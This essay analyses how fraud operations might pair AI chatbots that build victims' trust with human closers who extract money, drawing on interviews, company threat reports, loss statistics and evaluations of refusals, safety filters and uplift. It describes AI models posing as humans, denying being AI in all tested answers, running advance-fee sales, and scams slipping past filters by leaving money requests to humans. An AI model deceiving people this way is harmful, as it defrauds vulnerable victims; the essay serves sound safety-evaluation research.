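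The agent could hardly have matched the staff if disclosure still cut purchases by 80 per cent. But the comparison leaves out everyone who never started a chat, and people who dislike machines may have closed the window on reading the introduction. The visitors had also come to the site themselves, perhaps intending to buy something, while the customers in the 2019 experiment had answered an unexpected call. The trial is good evidence that a disclosed AI agent can sell to willing customers, but it provides little evidence about whether one can persuade reluctant customers.

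Vendors' figures are most favourable for screening. The marketing company Centerfield compared AI and human handling of 72,767 calls from people seeking car insurance in May and June 2026. It reports that the AI passed on about the same share of callers as human staff did and about the same share went on to buy, while the cost per call fell by about 83 per cent. This resembles the credit-card arrangement, with newer voice technology. But Centerfield doesn't present the figures as a randomised trial, and the callers had made contact themselves.

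Modern voice agents can also handle longer conversations with people who want something from them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or AI voice agents. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more acceptances and better retention, according to *Chatbot Interviewers Fill More Jobs*. But applicants have good reason to cooperate with an interviewer, so the trial doesn't test persuasion.

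Newer systems still seem to be weakest at persuasion. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a voice agent built from recordings of sales calls. In blind tests, the agent came close to human performance in the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuading customers and handling their objections. Results in debt collection are similar. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested language models on simulated debtors with varied personalities, and most models succeeded less than 75 per cent of the time.

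These results fit the way handoff pipelines divide work between machine and human, but the size of the gap in persuasion between the two is uncertain and may already be out of date. The telesales agent dates from 2025, and the simulated debtors may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones. None of the randomised trials tested a current voice agent that passes customers to a human salesperson, which would be the natural follow-up to the credit-card experiment.

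### When the victim notices no handover

In a romance-baiting scam, the model poses as a person, and the human closer may then pose as that same person. Katie believed that Ethan wrote every message. If a model had written the first few weeks of messages, her situation would have differed from those in all the handover experiments, so their findings apply only partly to such scams.

The penalty for being a machine should mostly disappear when the victim doesn't know about the model, because she has no reason to be curt with it and her promise to send money feels like a promise to a man she has grown close to. Whether the lasting damage that Choi and colleagues found would also disappear depends on its cause. If borrowers resented the machine for being a machine, concealing the model avoids the problem. If clumsy conversation put them off, the human who takes over will face a victim who is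 already less willing, even if she believes a human wrote every message.

But concealment also deprives the closer of an advantage. When the lender's staff took over on day 6, borrowers could tell they were now answering to a person, which may explain some of the rapid recovery. A closer who takes over as Ethan doesn't get this benefit, because the victim thought Ethan was human all along, and so can do better than the model only through judgement and persuasion.

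The lender also had nearly a year to recover from a bad start. It could keep calling the borrower, report them to credit agencies and call their parents. A scam victim who becomes suspicious in the first week can block the account, and the closer may never get a second chance. The upset customers on Taobao may therefore be a better guide than the borrowers to what happens after a chatbot arouses suspicion, because they, like the scam victim, are already inclined to leave when a person takes over and has to win them back.

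A closer posing as Ethan also has to stay in character, whereas an employee who takes over a call can introduce themselves and ask the customer to explain again. The change is easier to hide in text than on the phone, and the closer can read the earlier messages. Date Bait resembles a call centre more closely than Katie's case does, because its mentor is introduced openly.

If the victim does discover that Ethan was a chatbot, the consequences would probably be worse than in the loan experiment, because the victim would also learn that the relationship was false. In the experiment, customers who learned late in the call that they had been talking to a bot could still take a genuine loan.

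Merely suspecting that a caller is an AI may offer less protection. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a survey of 4,100 American adults who heard or read scam calls. The caller's persuasiveness was the strongest predictor of compliance, whether people thought the caller was human or AI. People who often used AI were no better at recognising AI voices. However, these were one-off calls in a survey, and participants had no money at stake.

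The effect on closers depends on whether the model asks for money. A model that only builds trust resembles the credit-card bot. It removes people who lose interest and sends closers the promising ones, and skilled closers should benefit most. A model that also collected small payments would show closers who the best victims were, and closers could then ask them for more. Unlike the lender's staff, who were left with harder cases after the upgrade, closers would still have the best cases to work on, because a borrower who has repaid owes nothing more, whereas Katie's first $1,000 was the start of losses of over $130,000.

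## How documented fraud operations divide the work

Scam compounds passed victims from one worker to another before they had language models. Gressel and colleagues give the fullest account of this practice, based on interviews with 145 people who had worked in the industry, 127 of whom described systematic handovers. One said that a manager took over the account once the victim had agreed to invest. Another built each relationship until it seemed stable, then transferred the account to a different team and never learned how that team got the money.

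These workers transferred the whole account, so the next writer kept the persona's name, photographs and message history. If Ethan's operation worked this way, Katie would have seen nothing change. She might also have had more than one correspondent before the transfer, since several workers often shared the trust-building. Face-swapping software lets workers share a persona on video too. One interviewee belonged to an all-male team that posed as soldiers and made its video calls from a single laptop that changed the caller's face.

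Junior workers also collected the information the team used to decide which victims to keep pursuing. In the first few conversations, they had to find out a victim's job, family background, daily routine and experience of investing. The team then dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or stayed suspicious. In effect, the compounds already had a deferral rule, which people applied by hand. But Gressel and colleagues don't report what share of victims reached the senior staff, or how many the senior staff could have handled, so we can't tell whether these operations were short of senior staff or of victims ready to be passed to them.

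### One division among hundreds

The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. They spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and to 30 more senior people, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, they took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews. Two researchers separately sorted a shared set of interviews into themes and agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it less likely that one person's reading shaped the findings, but it doesn't show whether the interviewees remembered correctly.

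This sample is much better for studying the front stage than the closing stage. At most 30 interviewees could have been closers, and some of those were smugglers or launderers. Much of the study's account of extraction therefore comes from people who handed victims over and did not see what happened next.

The finding that 87 per cent of staff worked in the front stage comes from one division in Myanmar. Trafficking victims sketched its floor plans, and people from its personnel department confirmed the staffing figures, so 87 per cent is probably a good estimate for that division. The paper's abstract makes the much broader claim that the figure applies to scam labour in general. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in four countries, ranging from purpose-built complexes to converted casinos and apartment blocks. One interviewee described a similar structure at a company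 of about 100 people, where staff worked in teams of 12 and newcomers started by attracting "customers", but this account doesn't provide a second percentage.

A small error in this figure would greatly change the earlier estimate that the same staff could handle up to 7.7 times as many cases. The multiple would be 5 if the share were 80 per cent and 12.5 if it were 92 per cent.

### A writing aid for every worker

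Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in more detail in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on used ChatGPT in their daily work. Most used AI for the same few tasks: translating messages, making rough drafts more fluent, drafting replies from the chat history and swapping faces in short video calls. Workers copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the result back into the chat, so a person still handled every message.

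At most 11 of the 34 people (fewer than 35 per cent) described attempts at automation. Some operations used a model to vary their opening messages, and a few were running small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers saw automation increasing in first contact and early trust-building, but they heard of no operation that had automated all of it.

Where a machine handed over to a person, it did so very early. One insider said that bots sent the greetings and people took over when somebody replied. Such a bot saves the work of sending greetings, which already took little effort, and leaves almost all of the conversation to people.

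Machine translation could let the same number of closers handle more victims. Suppose a compound has four closers who each work in a different language. If all the victims who are ready this week speak Spanish, one closer is overloaded while the other three have no work. If a model translates, any free closer can take any victim. KT Smart Translation, one of the products that Di Girolamo examined, covered more than 100 languages and could translate chat records into Chinese at any time, so Chinese-speaking supervisors could follow conversations they couldn't otherwise read. Gressel's team doesn't report whether compounds now share closers across languages, but the mentors in Date Bait did write to Indonesian victims through ChatGPT.

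### Captive workers and paid models

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an API, which lets an operator's software send messages to a company's model. The paper gives no figures for either cost, but the interviews show how compounds keep the price of labour down. Workers are charged inflated prices for basic amenities and fall into debt. One company billed a worker for "breathing seaside air". Compounds also collect money when some workers leave, and one family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

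OpenAI found similar bookkeeping in the network it described in July 2026, which was probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Users had ChatGPT help with records of workers' debts, salary deductions, loan repayments and disciplinary fines. If workers pay for much of their own upkeep, and their families may later pay a ransom, software might still cost more than the workers do even if model prices fall.

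Captive workers still cost a syndicate money, because it has to recruit, house and guard them and secure protection from local authorities. When one worker asked to stop, a team leader replied that the company had spent a great deal on bringing them to Cambodia and wanted the money back. Operators also gave workers strict instructions to avoid Chinese AI models because they feared the Chinese government was watching, which ruled out some of the cheaper models.

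The fake dating apps that Anthropic described in September 2026 show that model access was affordable for at least one kind of fraud. Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or 169,000 a day. A person sending one message a minute for a 12-hour shift would send 720, so matching Claude's output would take about 234 people, nearly as many as the 261 front-stage workers in the Myanmar division. But the studio's alternative was to pay gig workers, so the case suggests that a model can be cheaper than paid labour but doesn't show whether it is cheaper than forced labour.

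Compound operators were still investing in places to keep people. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that included flights, meals and accommodation, although an AI model might have been able to do the chatters' work.

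Giving captive workers better software is also cheaper than replacing them. Koorimannil, who told AP that he chatted with more than 100 people in a shift, was doing on a large scale what had been only a small trial in the compounds Gressel's team heard about. As long as a compound can raise each worker's output this way, it has less reason to pay for a chatbot that works alone.

### Why the closers are still people

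Some of the reasons insiders give for keeping people in the closing stage concern skill, since a closer has to improvise, notice how the victim feels and answer objections as they come up. Others concern work the victim never sees, such as running the fake investment platform, inventing transactions and laundering the money. These are good reasons to have experienced people in the operation, but not all of them require a person to write the messages, because a model could talk to the victim while people ran the platform.

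Syndicates may also use senior staff for security as well as skill. A junior worker who handled payments could steal them or tell the police how the money moved. A worker who didn't know how the other team got the money was less of a risk to the company. Software poses less of this risk, so the rule that junior workers must not close is only weak evidence that syndicates would refuse to let a model do it.

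The study's abstract nevertheless concludes that romance-baiting scams "may be amenable to full-scale LLM automation". The findings it lists mostly concern friendly conversation: the share of front-stage labour, the seven-day trial of trust, and tests of safety filters. The closest thing to evidence about closing is the trial's final request that volunteers install an app, which cost them nothing. Gressel and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a model could do much of the front stage, but much less that it could do the closing.

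The interviews also suggest that closers are promoted from junior roles. One worker described a ladder from newcomer to team leader to supervisor, with better pay at each level and, for supervisors, the freedom to come and go. If managers learned to handle victims by doing junior work, an operation that replaced its junior workers with a model would lose its way of training closers. It could rely on its existing closers for some time, but would then have to recruit new ones from other operations or train them another way. Nobody seems to have studied how long it takes to train a closer.

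### Chatbot, receptionist and mentor

Date Bait, the fraud against young Indonesian men, is the clearest documented case of a criminal handoff pipeline. OpenAI traced it to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The network's internal reports tracked the performance of three departments: "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Lead Generation presumably made first contact, and the Reception Team built trust. OpenAI doesn't say which department the mentors belonged to.

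The operation used a chatbot as a receptionist but also had a human reception team. Once the chatbot had sent a man to Telegram, the team and automated messages continued the flirtation and persuaded him to join a fake dating platform. OpenAI doesn't report what share of these messages a person wrote. If people wrote most of them, the chatbot did little more than start the flirtation and send men to Telegram, and it saved much less labour than a model that built all the trust itself would have.

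People and software also shared the closing stage. The mentor set tasks that required payment, such as buying a "VIP card" and paying a hotel deposit. The platform made these payments look worthwhile by displaying AI-generated announcements that congratulated imaginary clients on bonuses and prizes. At the end, the scammers invented further fees to extract one last large sum. ChatGPT also translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, so work could be handed over across a language barrier within the operation as well as between the scammers and the victim.

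The only evidence of Date Bait's size is the scammers' own messages, which point to an income of thousands of dollars a day and probably hundreds of victims a month. These figures imply fairly small losses per victim. Even with an income of $9,000 a day and only 100 victims a month, the average loss would be $2,700, and with $4,000 a day and 400 victims it would be $300. One letter that OpenAI published demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI gives as $12,000 but is closer to $1,200 at recent exchange rates.

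If these estimates are roughly right, a Date Bait victim brought in perhaps a hundredth of what Katie lost. By Herley's reasoning, an operation that earns so little from each victim can't afford much human conversation, so it has more reason to automate than a romance-baiting operation does. The clearest example of a handoff pipeline may therefore come from scams that earn little per victim, where a chatbot pays for itself soonest.

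### Software for passing victims on

A pipeline needs a way to record each victim's progress and tell the next worker what has happened. Compounds can buy software that does this. Di Girolamo studied SCRM Champion, part of a suite sold under the name 007TG, which had a system for tracking and transferring targets. It brought conversations from 15 messaging and social media platforms onto one screen.

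In 2024, someone apparently connected with 007TG posted a job for an engineer to build a system that would log new conversations, let users check whether a colleague had already spoken to a target, and let them share their targets with others for review. The company later advertised automatic transfers and follow-ups. An operation that worked this way would already keep the records needed for a handover, so replacing the first worker with a model would be a smaller change than building a pipeline from scratch.

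According to the Associated Press, the analytics company TRM Labs traced tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency to scammers who had bought the tools covered in the investigation. That money can't be attributed to the AI features, because the buyers were running scams anyway and may have used the software mainly for translation.

The evidence about the handover features is also indirect. Di Girolamo interviewed scammers who had used the tools, but learned about many of the features from the vendors' advertising, technical documents and job postings. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so he couldn't tell exactly which models it used. 007TG blamed hackers when it shut down in December 2025, and the shutdown prevented further research.

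KT Smart Translation also included a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users could give it information about a profession, and it would suggest replies suited to someone in that field. This could let a worker with little education pose as an engineer or an investment expert, for example. If such a tool works well enough, closers need less skill, and the shortage of closers could ease even if no stage of the fraud is automated.

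### When the model itself does the talking

Most documented cases, including the Poipet network, are still AI-assisted fraud, in which a person runs the conversation. OpenAI believes the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets, but doesn't report a chatbot talking to any of them by itself. The scammers mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI couldn't verify.

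AI can help a few workers pose as a crowd around one victim, which is a different kind of gain from helping one worker talk to more victims. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that invited targets to join WhatsApp groups about investing. A target who joined would see half a dozen accounts in lively discussion, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had produced the whole discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

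AI-assisted scammers also target people who have already lost money to fraud. In a case OpenAI calls "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover fraud victims' losses for an upfront fee. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake bar association cards. These victims have already shown a willingness to pay, so the scammers can skip most of the front stage. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scammers bought victims' names from other scammers, but an operation that sold such names would in effect add another handover, to a closer in another company.

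In the dating-app network, by contrast, the model talked to the targets. Even the gig workers who made the video calls wrote little. Anthropic found that a smaller model from another company offered them three replies, and a worker only had to tap one. The worker's choice overrode any automatic reply Claude was about to send. The operators' software also tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. The operators could have used that information to decide when a real person should appear, though Anthropic doesn't report that they did.

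The table compares the main cases.

| Operation | Who handles the early conversation | Who gets the money out of the target | Basis for its reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds described to Gressel and colleagues | Junior workers using ChatGPT | Senior specialists | Interviews, and staffing data from one division |
| Poipet network (OpenAI) | Workers using ChatGPT | Workers using ChatGPT | Scammers' own messages |
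| Date Bait (OpenAI) | A chatbot, then people and automated messages | Human mentors using ChatGPT | Scammers' own messages |
| Dating-app network (Anthropic) | Claude, with some gig workers | The app's payment system | Activity on Anthropic's service |

Only the last two cases are frauds in which a model itself talked to the targets, and neither involved a fake investment. None of these cases involved a model that built trust with someone for weeks before a human closer took their savings. Workers in compounds do hand trusting victims to specialists, and Claude has kept up conversations with thousands of people at once, but it is unknown whether any syndicate has combined the two.

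The cases are also a poor guide to how common such pipelines are. OpenAI and Anthropic see only what happens on their own services, and they publish the cases they find notable. A syndicate that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would not appear in their reports.

### What the loss figures count

Official statistics don't separate the two kinds of fraud either. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first published a figure for AI-related crime in its report on 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article about that report, the center received 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion reported to it that year. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Scammers may use AI most in the kinds of fraud that were already the most expensive, so the higher average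 doesn't mean that AI doubled the losses.

The category is very broad. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as complaints that "reported AI-related information". PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* lists fake social media profiles, personalised conversations and other synthetic content among the ways criminals use AI. The category could include both a victim who saw a faked celebrity video and then dealt only with people, and one who chatted with a bot for a month.

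Romance-baiting is hard to isolate in the loss figures, even without asking whether AI was involved. The complaint center, known as IC3, lists 2025 losses of $8.6 billion for investment fraud and $929 million for confidence and romance fraud, and Katie's case could belong in either category. The Federal Trade Commission received more than 70,000 reports of romance scams that year, with losses of $1.47 billion, according to ICIJ (2026), an international group of investigative journalists. The average loss was about $21,000 per report, close to the $20,000 average that an FBI agent gave the journalists.

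Most fraud losses probably go unreported. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, according to Di Girolamo. The Federal Trade Commission estimated the true cost that year at nearly $200 billion, about 16 times as much, according to the Associated Press. People who are ashamed of having been deceived by someone they loved may be especially unlikely to report it.

Another problem with the AI figure is that it depends on what victims noticed. A man who lost money to Date Bait might remember the mentor who pressed him to pay but have no idea that the first receptionist was a chatbot, so he would have no AI-related information to report. The better a model passes for a person in the front stage, the less often its victims will appear in the official count of AI fraud.

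## What tests of a model on its own miss

Crime statistics record a fraud only after somebody has lost money, so AI companies and government institutes test models to find out earlier what they could contribute to one. Refusal tests count how often a model declines harmful requests, and filter tests check whether separate software recognises harmful messages. Capability tests show whether a model can complete a harmful task unaided. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't. A handoff can weaken each of these tests, because a person may do the part of the crime that would have revealed the danger.

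### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal test needs a request that the model can recognise as harmful, but in a handoff pipeline the operator might ask the model only to be friendly.

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for the UK's AI Security Institute. They sent each model fixed series of 12 prompts about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses, covering every stage from planning to expansion. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6 for how readily a criminal could use them. About 88 per cent scored 1 or 2, which meant a refusal or generic information, and 5.6 per cent contained ready-to-use material or better. The share with such material was 22.5 per cent for models with their safety training removed. Mai and colleagues concluded that models gave criminals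 little useful information unless the criminals put serious effort into defeating the safeguards.

But a pipeline mainly needs labour from a model, and these tests covered only requests for advice. No model had to talk to a victim. Some prompts described an organised group with specialised roles, but this made little difference to the scores, which is unsurprising because nobody actually did the specialists' work. The newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also from 2025.

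In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions described the sale plainly and used no tricks to get round safeguards. Each model held 120 conversations with a simulated buyer, who paid in advance in 61 per cent of conversations across all ten models. The table shows five of the models.

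| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |

Opus and GPT-6.1 would look almost equally unsafe by refusal count, although buyers lost money to GPT-6.1 more than three times as often. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money. This is clearly better for a model that works alone, but it can mislead when a person is waiting to take over. Opus's 88 concessions count as safe because the conversations ended there. In a pipeline, each would give a human closer a buyer who wanted the furniture and had already agreed to a delivery. The closer would still have to change the terms, and some buyers would refuse.

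The payment rates themselves don't predict how people would behave, because the same model played both seller and buyer, and the buyer's instructions mentioned a simulation.

Some companies test longer conversations in which the harm emerges gradually. Anthropic describes a romance-scam test of Claude Opus 4.7 that was designed to escalate, and reports that the model could generally identify when a user's requests were moving towards harm. But the objection to its similar test of Claude Opus 5 also applies here, because a pipeline may use the model only for the friendly part of the scam.

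A model might also protect people by admitting that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues gave three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona, then asked each five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 answers. Those models are old, and newer ones may do better. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state something false when it judged the harm to be low, and it could easily judge a friendly chat under a false name that way.

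### Filtering friendly messages

Developers can also run a filter, a separate program that checks messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues written by GPT-4.1. Each dialogue covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day and no request for money. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of the dialogues for realism. For comparison, the researchers also tested the filters on 250 dialogues of each of three other kinds. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

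| Dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Every flag in the romance-baiting row was for the wrong reason, so none counts as a correct detection. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed a joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

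The 18.8 per cent may be mostly due to the length of the dialogues. At 40 turns a day, a dialogue has 280 turns, and a filter that wrongly flagged one turn in about 1,340 would flag 18.8 per cent of such dialogues. A stricter filter is not an easy solution, because if it wrongly flagged one turn in 100, it would flag about 94 per cent of conversations of that length, including those of real couples.

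Two of the three filters were designed to detect abusive language, not fraud, so their zero detection rates are weak evidence of what a filter built for fraud could do. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it recognised scams that contained threats or demands for money but failed when the test left those out, as a handoff to a human would.

More recent studies have tested language models as scam detectors. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), four off-the-shelf models recognised scam texts that followed a common template but had trouble with romance and wrong-number messages, which are meant to get a reply. They also flagged many harmless messages. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested models that followed a conversation turn by turn and could intervene. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in time in 120 of 240 scams and wrongly in one of 60 legitimate conversations. The smaller Llama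 3.1 8B intervened in 58 scams and wrongly in 19 legitimate conversations, while Qwen2.5-7B never intervened.

Reading the whole conversation should help a model detect scams. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could detect romance scams effectively when it had the earlier messages. But one of the stages it looked for was the request for money, which in a pipeline may be made in a different account or app. The available test conversations are also short. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) introduced 278 conversations with a median of 14 turns, and only 12 of them were romance scams.

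Newer detectors do better than the filters that Gressel's team tested, at least on scams that become visible within the conversation. But none of these studies tested a current detector on weeks of friendly messages that end before anyone mentions money.

### A task with four steps

A capability test usually asks whether a model can complete a whole task. Imagine a task with four steps, each of which can begin only if the one before it succeeded. A model succeeds at 95, 90, 90 and 5 per cent of its attempts at the four steps. Its chance of completing the task is

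0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.038,

or 3.8 per cent. Evaluators who saw only that number would probably conclude that the model was no use for the task. Now suppose that a person takes over for the last step and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The chance becomes

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.46,

or 46 per cent, which is twelve times higher with the same model.

The overall score can also hide large differences between models. The next table adds a second model that is mediocre at everything.

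| | First three steps | Last step | Whole task alone | With a person on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95%, 90%, 90% | 5% | 3.8% | 46% |
| Model B | 50%, 50%, 50% | 31% | 3.9% | 7.5% |

A standalone evaluation would rate the two models as equally dangerous. That is accurate for someone who has nobody to do the last step, but Model A is six times as useful to an operation that has people to do that step. Evaluators could anticipate this difference if they reported the success rate at each step, which takes little more work than reporting the total.

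The example assumes that the person's 60 per cent success rate doesn't depend on who did the earlier steps. If targets became suspicious at the handover and the rate fell to 30 per cent, the pipeline would complete 23 per cent of its cases, which is still six times the model's own score.

Some tests of persuasion measure little except the last step of a scam, getting the target to pay. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, as *I Do Intend to Deliver* describes it, one model plays a con artist trying to get money from another that has supposedly just received $100. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much. A model could score badly on this test and still be good at keeping a lonely person company for a month.

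How much a test shows also depends on whether its targets are real people or simulated. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the model scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

### The seven-day trial

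The trial by Gressel and colleagues avoided that problem by using human targets. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mostly through the first author's university. Four took part in a pilot and ten later withdrew for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study, leaving 22 people aged from 18 to over 65. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people for a week. One of the two was actually a language model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that gave it a memory and made it text like a person.

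Each volunteer was to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Both partners followed week-long plans based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers then filled in three standard questionnaires about trust and connection.

Volunteers trusted the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007). If they trusted both equally, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The difference was clearest for emotional trust. The model also scored higher on reliability and on trust in an online contact, but those differences could more easily have been chance. Volunteers typically sent the model 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". When the partners asked volunteers to install an app, 46 per cent did so for the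 model and 18 per cent for the human.

These results are good evidence that a model can win a stranger's trust over a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel's team points out that the staff lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperate motives. A model that outperformed them might still do worse than someone who has run scams for a year.

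The app result is less certain than the trust result. In the group of 22, about ten people obeyed the model and four obeyed the human. The usual test for paired yes-or-no answers would give a p-value of 0.03 if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the model, but 0.18 if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps with different excuses. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model suggested a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful. The stakes were also low, as volunteers had no money at risk.

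Gressel's team argues that university volunteers probably know more about technology than typical victims, so other people may be in greater danger. That is plausible, but the volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, while a real target can ignore the first message. Some volunteers suspected that the model was an AI, but its replies persuaded nearly all of them otherwise. After the researchers revealed that one of each volunteer's two chat partners had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed some difference between the partners.

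The trial's main limitation for the question of handoffs is that it didn't include one. Each partner made its own request, so the trial tested the model on its own, with human targets. It shows that people can come to trust a model, but not whether a closer who took over on the seventh day could have used that trust. A third group, in which a person continued the model's conversation under the same name, would have tested this directly.

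### Uplift trials with people

An uplift trial is closer to how criminals work because people use the model however they choose. The most developed trials are in biology, where the fear is that models could help untrained people make a weapon.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The assisted novices also did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. An unskilled person can therefore make a model's results worse, in which case testing the model alone would overstate the danger from a novice who uses it.

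The result was very different in a real laboratory, where Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the laboratory work needed to build a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, which is four people against five in groups of about 76. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

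In reflections on this trial published by METR (2026), one researcher notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions. Benchmarks of the model alone therefore gave little idea of what novices could do with it in a laboratory. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and current ones might help more.

This trial with people has the same four-step problem. The headline figure counts a novice as a failure if they got further with a model but failed at one difficult step. A group that could hand that step to a specialist would benefit from all of the novice's progress. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several key points in the work, not only whether uplift occurred. Researchers could then combine the results with what a specialist would achieve.

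The participants' skill with AI also matters. Experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, said that participants often use the model less than researchers expect. Most of the experts thought participants in safety tests should have some training or experience with the model. A criminal who has used the same tool every day for a year will probably get more out of it than someone in an eight-week trial.

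*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that tests for dangerous uses are tests of a team of people and AI, and that testing the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks". The biology results support only part of this. Testing the model alone underestimates the risk when people are good at something the model does badly, as closers may be, but it can overestimate the risk when novices hinder the model.

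### Which people safety frameworks describe

In their safety frameworks, AI companies state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how 12 developers' frameworks described the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some were quite specific, such as the one from Magic, a coding company, which described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them, and those from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe these people at all.

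Several companies' frameworks cover skilled groups as well as novices. Anthropic's refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Meta's to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people. But Zhang surveyed weapons and hacking, the risks that nearly all the frameworks cover, and a syndicate that employs closers for fraud fits neither category.

Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds show how the human role can affect a judgement of risk. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. The higher threshold makes sense if nobody can get hold of an expert, but a group that already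 has one could benefit from a model that can't replace the expert but can take over the routine work. Fraud syndicates are in a similar position because they already have experts, their closers.

Some of Anthropic's biological tests involve people. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic also ran two uplift trials with that model. The card for Mythos 5.1 again includes tests run by people. Fraud seems to have no comparable tests. The published ones rely mostly on simulated victims, and in Gressel's trial the model had no skilled person helping it.

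### Why evaluators still test models alone

Tests of a model on its own are cheaper and easier to repeat than trials with people. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost about $18 to run and at most another $15 to grade. She published the prompts and code, so anyone can repeat the test on a new model within a day or so. Active Site's trial involved 153 people for up to eight weeks, and companies had released newer models by the time the results came out.

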